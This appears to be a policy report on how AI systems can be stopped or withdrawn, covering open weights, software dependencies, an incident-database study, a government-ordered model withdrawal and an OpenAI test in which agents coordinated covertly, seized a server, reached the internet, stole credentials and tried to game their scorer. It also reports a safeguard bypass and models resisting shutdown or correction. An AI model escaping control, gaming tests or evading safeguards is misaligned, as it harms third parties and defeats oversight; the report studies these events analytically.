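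If published models trail hosted ones by less than a year, switching off a dangerous hosted model may keep its abilities from the public for only a few months. After that, someone may publish a model that can do the same things, and no one will be able to withdraw it. Those months could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix vulnerable software.

### Whether takedowns still help

The *International AI Safety Report*, for which Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, contains the clearest official statement on published weights. They conclude that releases are irreversible and that no one can roll back all existing copies, but they still expect takedowns to hinder casual misusers.

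LLaMA, WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Stable Diffusion 1.5 all stayed available after attempts to withdraw them, which supports the finding on irreversibility. However, these cases are a biased sample, as the best-known worms are. If a developer deletes a model that only a few people have downloaded, it may disappear without anyone reporting it. Some published models therefore probably do disappear, although developers cannot guarantee that a recall will work.

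The evidence that takedowns deter casual users is weaker. GitHub's removal of 403 projects probably made LLaMA harder for beginners to obtain. But Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 cannot have deterred many people, because a copy soon appeared on the same site. Takedowns are therefore an effective barrier only if hosting sites keep removing new copies.

Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to find models that break their rules. The sites would also need a reason to remove a model, and Hugging Face had no obvious legal ground for removing WizardLM-2 because the model's licence allowed anyone to share it.

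### The case for publishing weights

Most people who download models have lawful purposes, and several benefits of releasing weights depend on the developer being unable to take the model back. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, which prevents scientists from repeating experiments. A scientist with a downloaded model can run the same version years later. Researchers also need the weights to study how a model works internally, and outside auditors can use them to check a developer's claims.

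Publishing weights also lets more people run and adapt AI models themselves. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Developers can train a model to work better in a language that large companies neglect, without the high cost of building one from scratch.

A security incident in July 2026 showed the value of having an alternative supplier. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site's security team asked a leading commercial model to analyse records of the attack. The model's safeguards blocked the request because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. ThreatDown reports that the team switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept sensitive data in-house. Ng argues that the episode shows that open models make cyber defence easier.

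It does show that a provider's restrictions can hinder defenders. But commercial providers could also solve this problem without publishing weights, by giving vetted security teams less restricted access. Those teams would still depend on the provider.

That dependence matters for ordinary businesses too. When the US government's export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models in June 2026, customers had no way to keep using them, as they could have with downloaded models. Likewise, the bank with its own copy of Deskhand could continue serving customers if Northgate went bankrupt, raised its prices or received a mistaken shutdown order. But the bank could also keep using a version that Northgate had urgent reasons to stop.

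Applications can still share weaknesses when models are openly released. Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the applications that use it, and each user would have to install the correction.

### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open release also argue that critics measure its danger against the wrong baseline. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring *marginal risk*, the risk a published model adds beyond that already posed by hosted models or older technology such as web search. If a dozen free programs can write fraudulent emails as convincing as Deskhand's, publishing Deskhand adds little danger.

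They applied this test to research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams. In most cases, the studies had not clearly measured the extra risk. This was a fair criticism of claims that open models had been shown to be dangerous, but it did not establish that the extra risk was small. Kapoor and colleagues expected this risk to change as models and society's defences improved.

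Bengio and colleagues reply that small increases can add up. If each of ten successive releases raises the chance of a certain kind of attack by 5 percent compared with the release before it, the chance ends up 63 percent higher than at the start. Because every published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, a series of individually acceptable decisions can lead to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the outset.

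A comparison with hosted models can also miss the value of being able to restrict or withdraw a model later. Suppose Deskhand and a hosted rival are equally useful to hackers on the day Northgate publishes Deskhand's weights. The marginal risk of publishing them then appears to be zero. If someone discovers six months later that both models can break into hospital networks, the rival's provider can block that use or withdraw the model, but Northgate can do neither for the copies in circulation. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous.

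Neither reply justifies keeping every model private. If a model is much less capable than the leading systems, a later discovery is less likely to reveal a serious new danger, and the benefits to researchers and small businesses may easily outweigh the risk. Tse and colleagues would therefore require only light checks before such models are released, and the most intensive checks for any model that surpasses the best hosted systems.

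## Software that is kept running because others depend on it

The gas supplier that put Deskhand on its emergency line can turn it off in a minute. Unlike the scattered copies of a published model, Deskhand is easy to find, and nobody disputes who may stop it. But the supplier has dismissed its night operators, so turning off Deskhand would also shut down the emergency line. Software is an *embedded dependency* when other systems rely on it and would break if it were removed. This kind of dependence also builds up around ordinary programs, often without anyone choosing it.

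### Log4j and the missing customer list

Log4j is a free component that records what a Java program is doing. Developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in it, now known as Log4Shell, to the non-profit foundation that supports the project. Attackers could easily use the flaw to gain broad control of a computer. Someone else made the flaw public before a corrected version was generally available.

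The biggest difficulty was finding Log4j. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, nobody had a "customer list" for the component or a record of the products that contained it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about the work of sixteen full-time people for a year. Installing the corrected version could also disrupt the systems that used Log4j.

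The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. It found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. Its findings about attacks are less certain, because many organisations did not collect information about them and reporting was mostly voluntary.

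The forecast that the flaw would persist looks right so far. In 2025 developers downloaded vulnerable versions of Log4j more than 42 million times, or 13 percent of all Log4j downloads, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). Sonatype maintains Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, but it also sells tools for managing them. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* put the share at 41 percent in February and March 2022, and Cloud Wars put it at one in four a year after the flaw became public. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the 2025 share ranged from 8 to 29 percent, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*.

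Download counts are a poor guide to how many machines are vulnerable, because automated systems fetch the same components repeatedly. Three cloud companies account for more than 86 percent of Maven Central's traffic. But a measurement of programs in use gives a similar result. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites data from the security company Contrast Security showing that 12 percent of Java applications still used vulnerable versions of Log4j in late 2024.

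Sonatype blames ordinary working habits. A developer chooses a version once, and colleagues copy that choice into new projects for years. Log4j is also often included in another component, so no team feels responsible for updating it. Leaving it alone feels safer than making a change that might break something.

These users had a much easier task than the gas supplier would. They only had to install a free, corrected version of Log4j that did the same job. If millions of them had not managed that after four years, an order to remove Log4j altogether would have taken far longer to carry out. An AI model built into as many products would be even harder to replace, because no other model gives exactly the same answers.

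### Left-pad and a removal that lasted two and a half hours

*How One Developer Broke Node, Babel, and Thousands of Projects* (2016) describes left-pad, a few lines of code that added zeros or spaces to the left of text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had published it on npm, a registry of JavaScript components. In March 2016 npm gave the name of another of his components, kik, to the messaging company Kik. Koçulu responded by removing all 273 of his components from the registry, including left-pad.

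A project that uses a component from npm usually downloads it when someone builds or installs the project, rather than keeping a permanent copy. Programs already running therefore carried on, but builds and installations began to fail. In its account of the incident, npm reports hundreds of failures a minute from shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 22. Most of the affected developers had probably never heard of left-pad, because they used components that relied on other components that relied on it.

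Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, published a replacement that worked identically. Many projects still failed because they used a component that specifically required version 0.0.3 of left-pad, and Westland's replacement was version 1.0.0. The registry did not let anyone reuse an old version number, so npm's staff restored the original from a backup, which they had never done before. They finished at 4:55 p.m.

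Koçulu had the authority and the technical means to withdraw his work, but the registry reversed his decision the same afternoon because too many people needed the code. npm then announced that it would make components harder to remove if their removal would break others. Some registries had already gone further. *A single Node of failure* describes the registry for the Rust language, where a developer can "yank" a release, which keeps it out of new projects but leaves it available to those that already use it. In this report's terms, yanking is a withdrawal without a recall. The rule protects people who depend on a component, but it would also leave a dangerous component in every project that already contained it.

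Left-pad was safe, and Koçulu removed it in protest, so the incident doesn't show that npm would have restored something harmful. If left-pad had been stealing passwords, npm would have had good reason to leave it offline and let the builds fail. The hard cases are those where keeping the component and removing it would both hurt people.

### Flash and its built-in expiry date

Adobe's Flash Player ran games, videos and interactive forms in web browsers, and was notorious for security flaws. In July 2017 Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020, which gave users almost three and a half years to prepare. It made the plan with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and named open web standards that could replace Flash.

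Adobe also built in a switch that stopped Flash Player from playing anything starting January 12, 2021. NDTV reported that the switch had been in earlier releases for some time, so people could not avoid it by skipping the final update. According to Data Horde, a group that archives online material, it worked by checking the date on the user's own computer. Adobe therefore did not need to find or contact the copies, or get anyone's permission. A developer could not put such a switch into a file of model weights, because the file does nothing by itself. The developer could add one to the program that runs the weights, but anyone with a copy of the weights could run them with a different program.

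Most of the web had stopped using Flash by then, but a railway depot in the Chinese city of Dalian still relied on it. On January 12, the depot's computers lost access to the local dispatch system. TechNode (2021) reported that staff spent 20 hours restoring an older version of Flash, and that automatic updates disabled it again at one point. The depot first described the repair in the style of a military thriller, then replaced that account with a brief statement that the problem had affected only newer computers and no trains. Kaspersky's *A world without Adobe Flash* (2021) notes that accounts differ on how severe the fault was, but all agree that the end of Flash caused it.

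The South African Revenue Service (SARS) had prepared much better. It had already moved its most heavily used forms, including those for personal and company income tax, to a newer standard and planned to move the rest in 2021. But it had misread Adobe's notice. In an apology, SARS (2021) said it had assumed that Flash would keep working after Adobe stopped supporting it. The forms it had not yet moved, including those for dividends tax and excise duties, stopped working on January 12.

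SARS then issued its own web browser, which still included Flash (McLeod, 2021, *No Flash?*). Kaspersky describes it as a stripped-down browser that opened only one website and ran only on Windows. Taxpayers had to send financial information through software that Adobe had tried to retire to protect them.

Adobe had made exceptions too. Administrators could list websites on which Flash would continue to run, and businesses that needed more time could buy support and security updates from a company called HARMAN, according to Adobe. This was a reasonable compromise because a business with a paid supplier is less likely to download an old copy from an unofficial site. It also let the organisations that depended on Flash most keep using it after it had ended for the public.

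Kaspersky doubts that a delayed switch is a good way to end such widely used software. A careful company tests each update on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but Flash's last update would have passed any such test in December and stopped working in January. Adobe could have reduced this risk by turning Flash off for an hour or two some months earlier. SARS would then have discovered its mistake in time to correct it.

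### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI made the mistake of giving GPT-4o's users no time to prepare for its removal. On August 7, 2025, it released GPT-5 and began removing several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows AI products closely, called the removal a big surprise. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) found that losing GPT-4o was the most common complaint in one online discussion with OpenAI's staff.

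Some users had become attached to GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who wrote that it had "helped me through anxiety, depression" and other dark periods. Others needed it for particular work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing the older models abruptly had been "a mistake", according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4o Back For Paid ChatGPT Users* reported that the company promised to give notice before future removals.

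OpenAI ran every copy of GPT-4o and could have turned the model off without any technical or legal obstacle. It changed its mind because of its customers. That was harmless if users merely preferred the model, but users can also become attached to a model that is bad for them, and OpenAI had already rolled back a harmfully flattering version of GPT-4o that April. VentureBeat reports one view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself a sign of this problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This explanation is plausible for some users but unfair to those who simply found GPT-4o better for creative writing.

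The second attempt went more smoothly. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had since made its newer models warmer and better at supporting creative work, in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people.

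Business customers got longer, until April 3, to use GPT-4o in custom assistants they had built. OpenAI automatically moved assistants that relied on retired models to newer ones. This prevented a sudden failure like the one at the Dalian depot, but an assistant could start giving different answers without its owner having tested the new model.

Software developers have kept access to GPT-4o the longest. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining versions from its API on January 14, 2027, almost a year after the model left ChatGPT. Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day because they also run on OpenAI's servers. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It gave three months for GPT-4o and did not explain why the notice was shorter. Some developers may be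 able to pay for dedicated computing capacity to keep using a retired model after its shutdown date, much as businesses could pay HARMAN to keep Flash.

### The Pentagon's attempt to phase out Claude

The US Defense Department had a stronger reason than most customers to stop using a model quickly, because the president had ordered it to. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. But he gave the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its products out of military contracts.

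An internal memo in early March gave military units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, with exemptions for critical national security work that had no workable alternative. Meanwhile, the armed forces kept using the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude supported intelligence and targeting work in the American strikes on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After these rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Defense Department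 could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

The judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether the military could manage without Claude. The exemptions are better evidence on the second question, because officials who publicly called the supplier a threat to national security still expected some units to need its product after the deadline. But the dispute was about the terms of use, and nobody claimed that Claude was malfunctioning. Commanders who thought it was giving them false targets would presumably have stopped using it sooner, whatever the inconvenience.

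### Notice, substitutes and an inventory

Advance notice gave people time to stop using Flash, but it helped only those who understood it and acted on it. SARS had several years' warning and was still caught out by one misunderstanding. However, it knew which forms used Flash and had dealt with the most used ones first, so income tax returns still worked after the cut-off.

A substitute has to work where people used the original. Westland's version of left-pad did exactly the same thing, but it had the wrong version number. GPT-5 was newer than GPT-4o and did better on many tests, yet some customers did not accept it as a replacement until OpenAI had changed the models that followed. Businesses need time to find out whether a new model suits them. OpenAI advises customers to send the same requests to the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch.

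To do that, a company must first know where it uses the old model. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best to Log4Shell understood where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act on it. Few could respond that well. The Board recommended better tools for producing a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

A similar list for AI would be harder to compile, because a hosted model doesn't leave a file on its users' computers that a search can find, as Log4j does. The furniture shop might buy accounting software whose maker has started using Deskhand to sort invoices, and the shop would have no copy of Deskhand to discover. Nikki Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer who discussed the AI Kill Switch Act with TechTarget, says that larger companies in particular "don't always know" when suppliers turn on AI functions in their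 products. She was describing what she sees in her practice and gave no figures, so we can't tell from her remark how common the problem is.

Users may get no notice in an emergency. OpenAI's promised notice periods don't apply when safety requires retiring a model faster, and Anthropic's customers lost two models abruptly in June 2026. Users then have only the inventory and substitute they prepared beforehand. If the gas supplier knew that its emergency line depended on Deskhand and kept two trained operators on call, a regulator could order Northgate to stop the model at once. Without that preparation, the regulator would have to either let the system keep giving dangerous advice or leave emergency calls unanswered.

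### Damage that outlasts the system

A company that can manage without an AI system may still not return to its earlier condition after it stops using one. Frimpong calls what is left behind "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds. The table applies them to the gas supplier after it has turned Deskhand off.

| Kind of debris | What remains | At the gas supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Distrust of the whole organisation | Callers no longer believe its safety advice |
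| Accountability | Repairs for which nobody is responsible | The supplier and Northgate send complaints to each other |
| Capability | Lost skills | No one on the staff can assess a leak by telephone |
| Data | The system's judgements in the records | Leaks that Deskhand wrongly classed as minor are still listed as minor |
| Procedural | Working methods that assume the system is there | Repair crews wait for a priority score that no one produces |
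| Equity | Harm to particular people that nobody has put right | An injured caller has received no compensation |

Frimpong acknowledges that these categories overlap, but separating them is useful because they need different remedies. Hiring experienced operators would restore the supplier's skills but wouldn't correct its records. If the supplier later used those records to train a replacement for Deskhand, the new system could learn the old one's mistakes.

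Frimpong also proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol, with documents for each step that an auditor could check. An organisation would first decide what should trigger a withdrawal and who must authorise it. When it withdrew a system, it would preserve the outputs and decision logs, record what people had actually used the system for, and review accidents and near misses. It would then examine its data, its working methods, the skills of its staff, and any lasting distrust or exclusion. Next, it would give people a way to challenge past decisions, name an officer responsible for the remaining risk, and carry out repairs. Finally, it would explain the changes to the public and record the lessons for future purchases.

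The protocol is a conceptual proposal from a single author, who reports no trial of it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports the claim that harm can outlast a system. Officials took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases that followed from the families' financial and administrative troubles, and turning off the algorithm did nothing to reunite the families. But one scandal cannot show how often such damage occurs after an ordinary withdrawal, or whether the protocol's 13 steps would have reduced it.

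The order of the protocol's steps is also better suited to recovering from a shutdown than to preparing for one, which is a weakness for systems like the gas supplier's. The organisation would assess its staff's lost skills at the seventh step and plan the system's replacement at the eleventh. The supplier needs operators on the telephones before it turns Deskhand off, so it would have to take both steps first.

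Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily, because they would have to record the evidence most likely to be used against them in court. He therefore suggests that regulators or large customers require it, and that the law protect those who report their failures honestly, as it does to some extent in aviation. Without that protection, he expects only the organisations with the least to hide to take part. But the protection would need limits, because people harmed by a system might need the same records to prove their claims.

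## How AI systems have been stopped so far

In about 80 percent of recorded incidents of AI harm, nothing stopped the system, according to Perez's study of the AI Incident Database. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative keeps this public catalogue of reported events in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment.

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers. The study dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, the models assigned one of six codes for what had stopped the system.

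| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 | 2.6% |

The technical cut-off, the closest to what most people mean by a kill switch, was the rarest of the five kinds of stop. People and institutions stopped most of the systems. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro. Only 13 of the 41 court orders came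 from private claims such as negligence or breach of contract, so victims' lawsuits have rarely stopped an AI system.

Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is over does not count as a stop, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that people usually tried to stop a system and failed. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall hit and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is among the 972. The shutdown premise held in that case, because the mall could stop the robots once they had proved harmful. Many other harms, such as car crashes, are over before anyone could react.

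### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

The models also classified each incident by whether someone could have stopped the system. In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone had the means to stop it but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the necessary legal authority or technology was missing. The models coded none of the incidents as impossible to stop even in principle, but the scale made that result likely because it counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to develop the technology.

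Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents and technology in the other 126. These proportions varied greatly with the type of harm and with how independently the system acted. The table breaks down the incidents by each.

| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By type of harm* | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
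| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| *By independence of the system* | | | |
| Tools that only produce an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, is Perez's main example of missing authority. American courts kept using it for bail and sentencing for years after researchers documented its errors and racial bias. Turning it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 illustrates missing technology. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and nothing in the car could have detected the danger in time. But 18 of the 51 physical harms with a technical gap involved chatbots or similar programs,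 and were mostly self-harm or the result of bad medical advice.

The finding that the gap is usually legal depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. Deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. The rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 percent. Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of them as technical, since nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

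The rule also shows that a "possible" stop may have little to do with switching off AI. A platform that deletes a deepfake stops the picture from spreading, but the model that made it keeps running. If someone made the picture with a downloaded image generator, a takedown law could work perfectly without affecting any copy of the generator.

The results for physical harms and agents depend much less on this rule and matter more for future systems. However, they are based on few incidents, only 35 for agents, and Perez did not plan this comparison in advance.

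### How reliable the figures are

Before Perez settled the disagreements, the two models' answers matched in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, 80 percent on what had stopped the system, and 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of these matches were due to chance. For example, the right answer to what had stopped the system was usually "nothing", so two careless coders who often gave that answer would often agree. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 on the three questions.

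The share of incidents with no stop holds up well despite this. It was 82.6 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Perez also resolved most close cases against his own argument, and resolving them the other way would raise the share to about 86 percent. The judgements about feasibility are much less reliable. The two models can also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

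The database contains only publicly reported incidents, which is a more serious limit. If Northgate noticed that Deskhand was disclosing addresses and turned it off before a journalist found out, the case would probably never appear. The study therefore cannot show how often attempts to stop AI succeed. Its six codes also do not distinguish a system that stayed off from one that came back, or record whether other copies were still running.

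Agents were stopped in 32 percent of incidents, and simple tools in 18 percent. Perez does not know whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Permits may partly explain the difference, since many of the agents were vehicles, which often need them, while chatbots do not. In 2021, California's motor vehicle department stopped Pony.ai from testing driverless cars by suspending its permit.

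Perez classified only two of the 1,213 incidents as involving a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both are weak examples, because a car or a chatbot can fail to respond properly without aiming to stay on. Researchers have found in laboratory tests that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

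### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The database snapshot was taken before the fastest large-scale stop of an advanced model so far. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it.

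Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone, though its other models stayed available.

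Americans lost access too, although the written order did not require Anthropic to cut them off. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

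The two sides disagreed about whether the model was dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

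Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government published no technical finding that outsiders could compare with these tests. The company says that government researchers also tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline on a Friday evening. No one has shown that the bypass led to an attack, so the withdrawal is not evidence that stopping a model prevents harm.

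### Doubts about the legal basis

The government has not published the order or said which law it relied on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the most likely source is the Export Administration Regulations. They cover technology as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

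It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Sending the model's weights abroad probably would, but customers never receive them. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to that use. The government could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. That would support blocking those answers, but Rozenshtein argues that to justify blocking all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

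The government lifted the order without settling this question. On June 26 it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it removed the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the withdrawal. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

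Perez considers the restoration better organised than the stop. The company fixed a specific fault, the government checked the fix, and access came back in stages, though no law required any of these steps.

### What the withdrawal did to users and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, the model it was recalling, to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could easily switch to older Claude models, which still worked. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses can have come to depend on it.

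Foreign governments had more to lose. Many US allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

The American government shares this fear about its own suppliers. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum required that no company be able to disable an AI system that US national security staff depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic disable AI systems for allied governments, which the memorandum forbids any supplier to do to the United States. A country that wants to avoid this could choose models it can run on its own computers. If many did so, a later American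 order to stop a dangerous model would reach fewer of that model's users.

### How Hugging Face stopped an intruder it could not identify

In July 2026, Hugging Face took the first step in stopping an attack on it by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never intended to release. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The groups concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

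OpenAI had already missed a chance to stop the tests. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to one of the test runs. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A week later, the agents' activity made an internal software server unavailable, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it and restricted what agents could do there. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet.

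They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. When it published this account on July 16, the company could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model or whose. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

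Removing the intruder from Hugging Face did not stop the tests that had produced it. OpenAI had to do that itself, in several steps.

| Date in July | Who acted | What they stopped | What was still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI | The internal server that agents had taken over | The models, which returned to testing on July 7 |
| By 16 | Hugging Face | The intruder's access to its systems | The tests at OpenAI |
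| 19 to 20 | OpenAI | The test runs, then any new ones | Other work with the same family of research models |
| 23 to 25 | OpenAI | All known work with that family, including training | One version that nobody had noticed |
| 29 | OpenAI | The overlooked version | No other version that OpenAI has reported |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about new activity inside OpenAI led to the investigation that connected its agents to the attack. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Both companies had also found the same outside account in their investigations. OpenAI made the connection seven days after the intrusion ended and nine days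 after it began.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is misleading, because the dates in its later report show that OpenAI found suspicious activity on its own systems only after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion on its side and told the public about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

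OpenAI's response on July 19 was also slow for a company that controlled all the machines involved. Its monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. In September, OpenAI described to Congress a 30-minute limit for verifying alerts. Under that limit, staff could have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

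### The two events and the five conditions

Anthropic could easily locate its models because it knew every place where they ran. Reaching them all was slightly harder because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services. The withdrawal covered those services too, although Anthropic needed extra time to restore access there. This went better than the retirement of two Claude models that Google Cloud kept running after Anthropic had turned them off. A developer and its resellers can evidently stop a hosted model together when a government order requires it.

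The withdrawal is weaker evidence of the government's authority to stop an AI system than it seems. The order covered only foreign nationals, so the government never had to show that it could stop Americans from using a model. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept both models running for tens of millions of people, which would have been a strange way to deal with a dangerous product. Anthropic also obeyed the order within hours, even though it considered the order unjustified. A company willing to defy the government, or one based in another country, would have been a much harder test.

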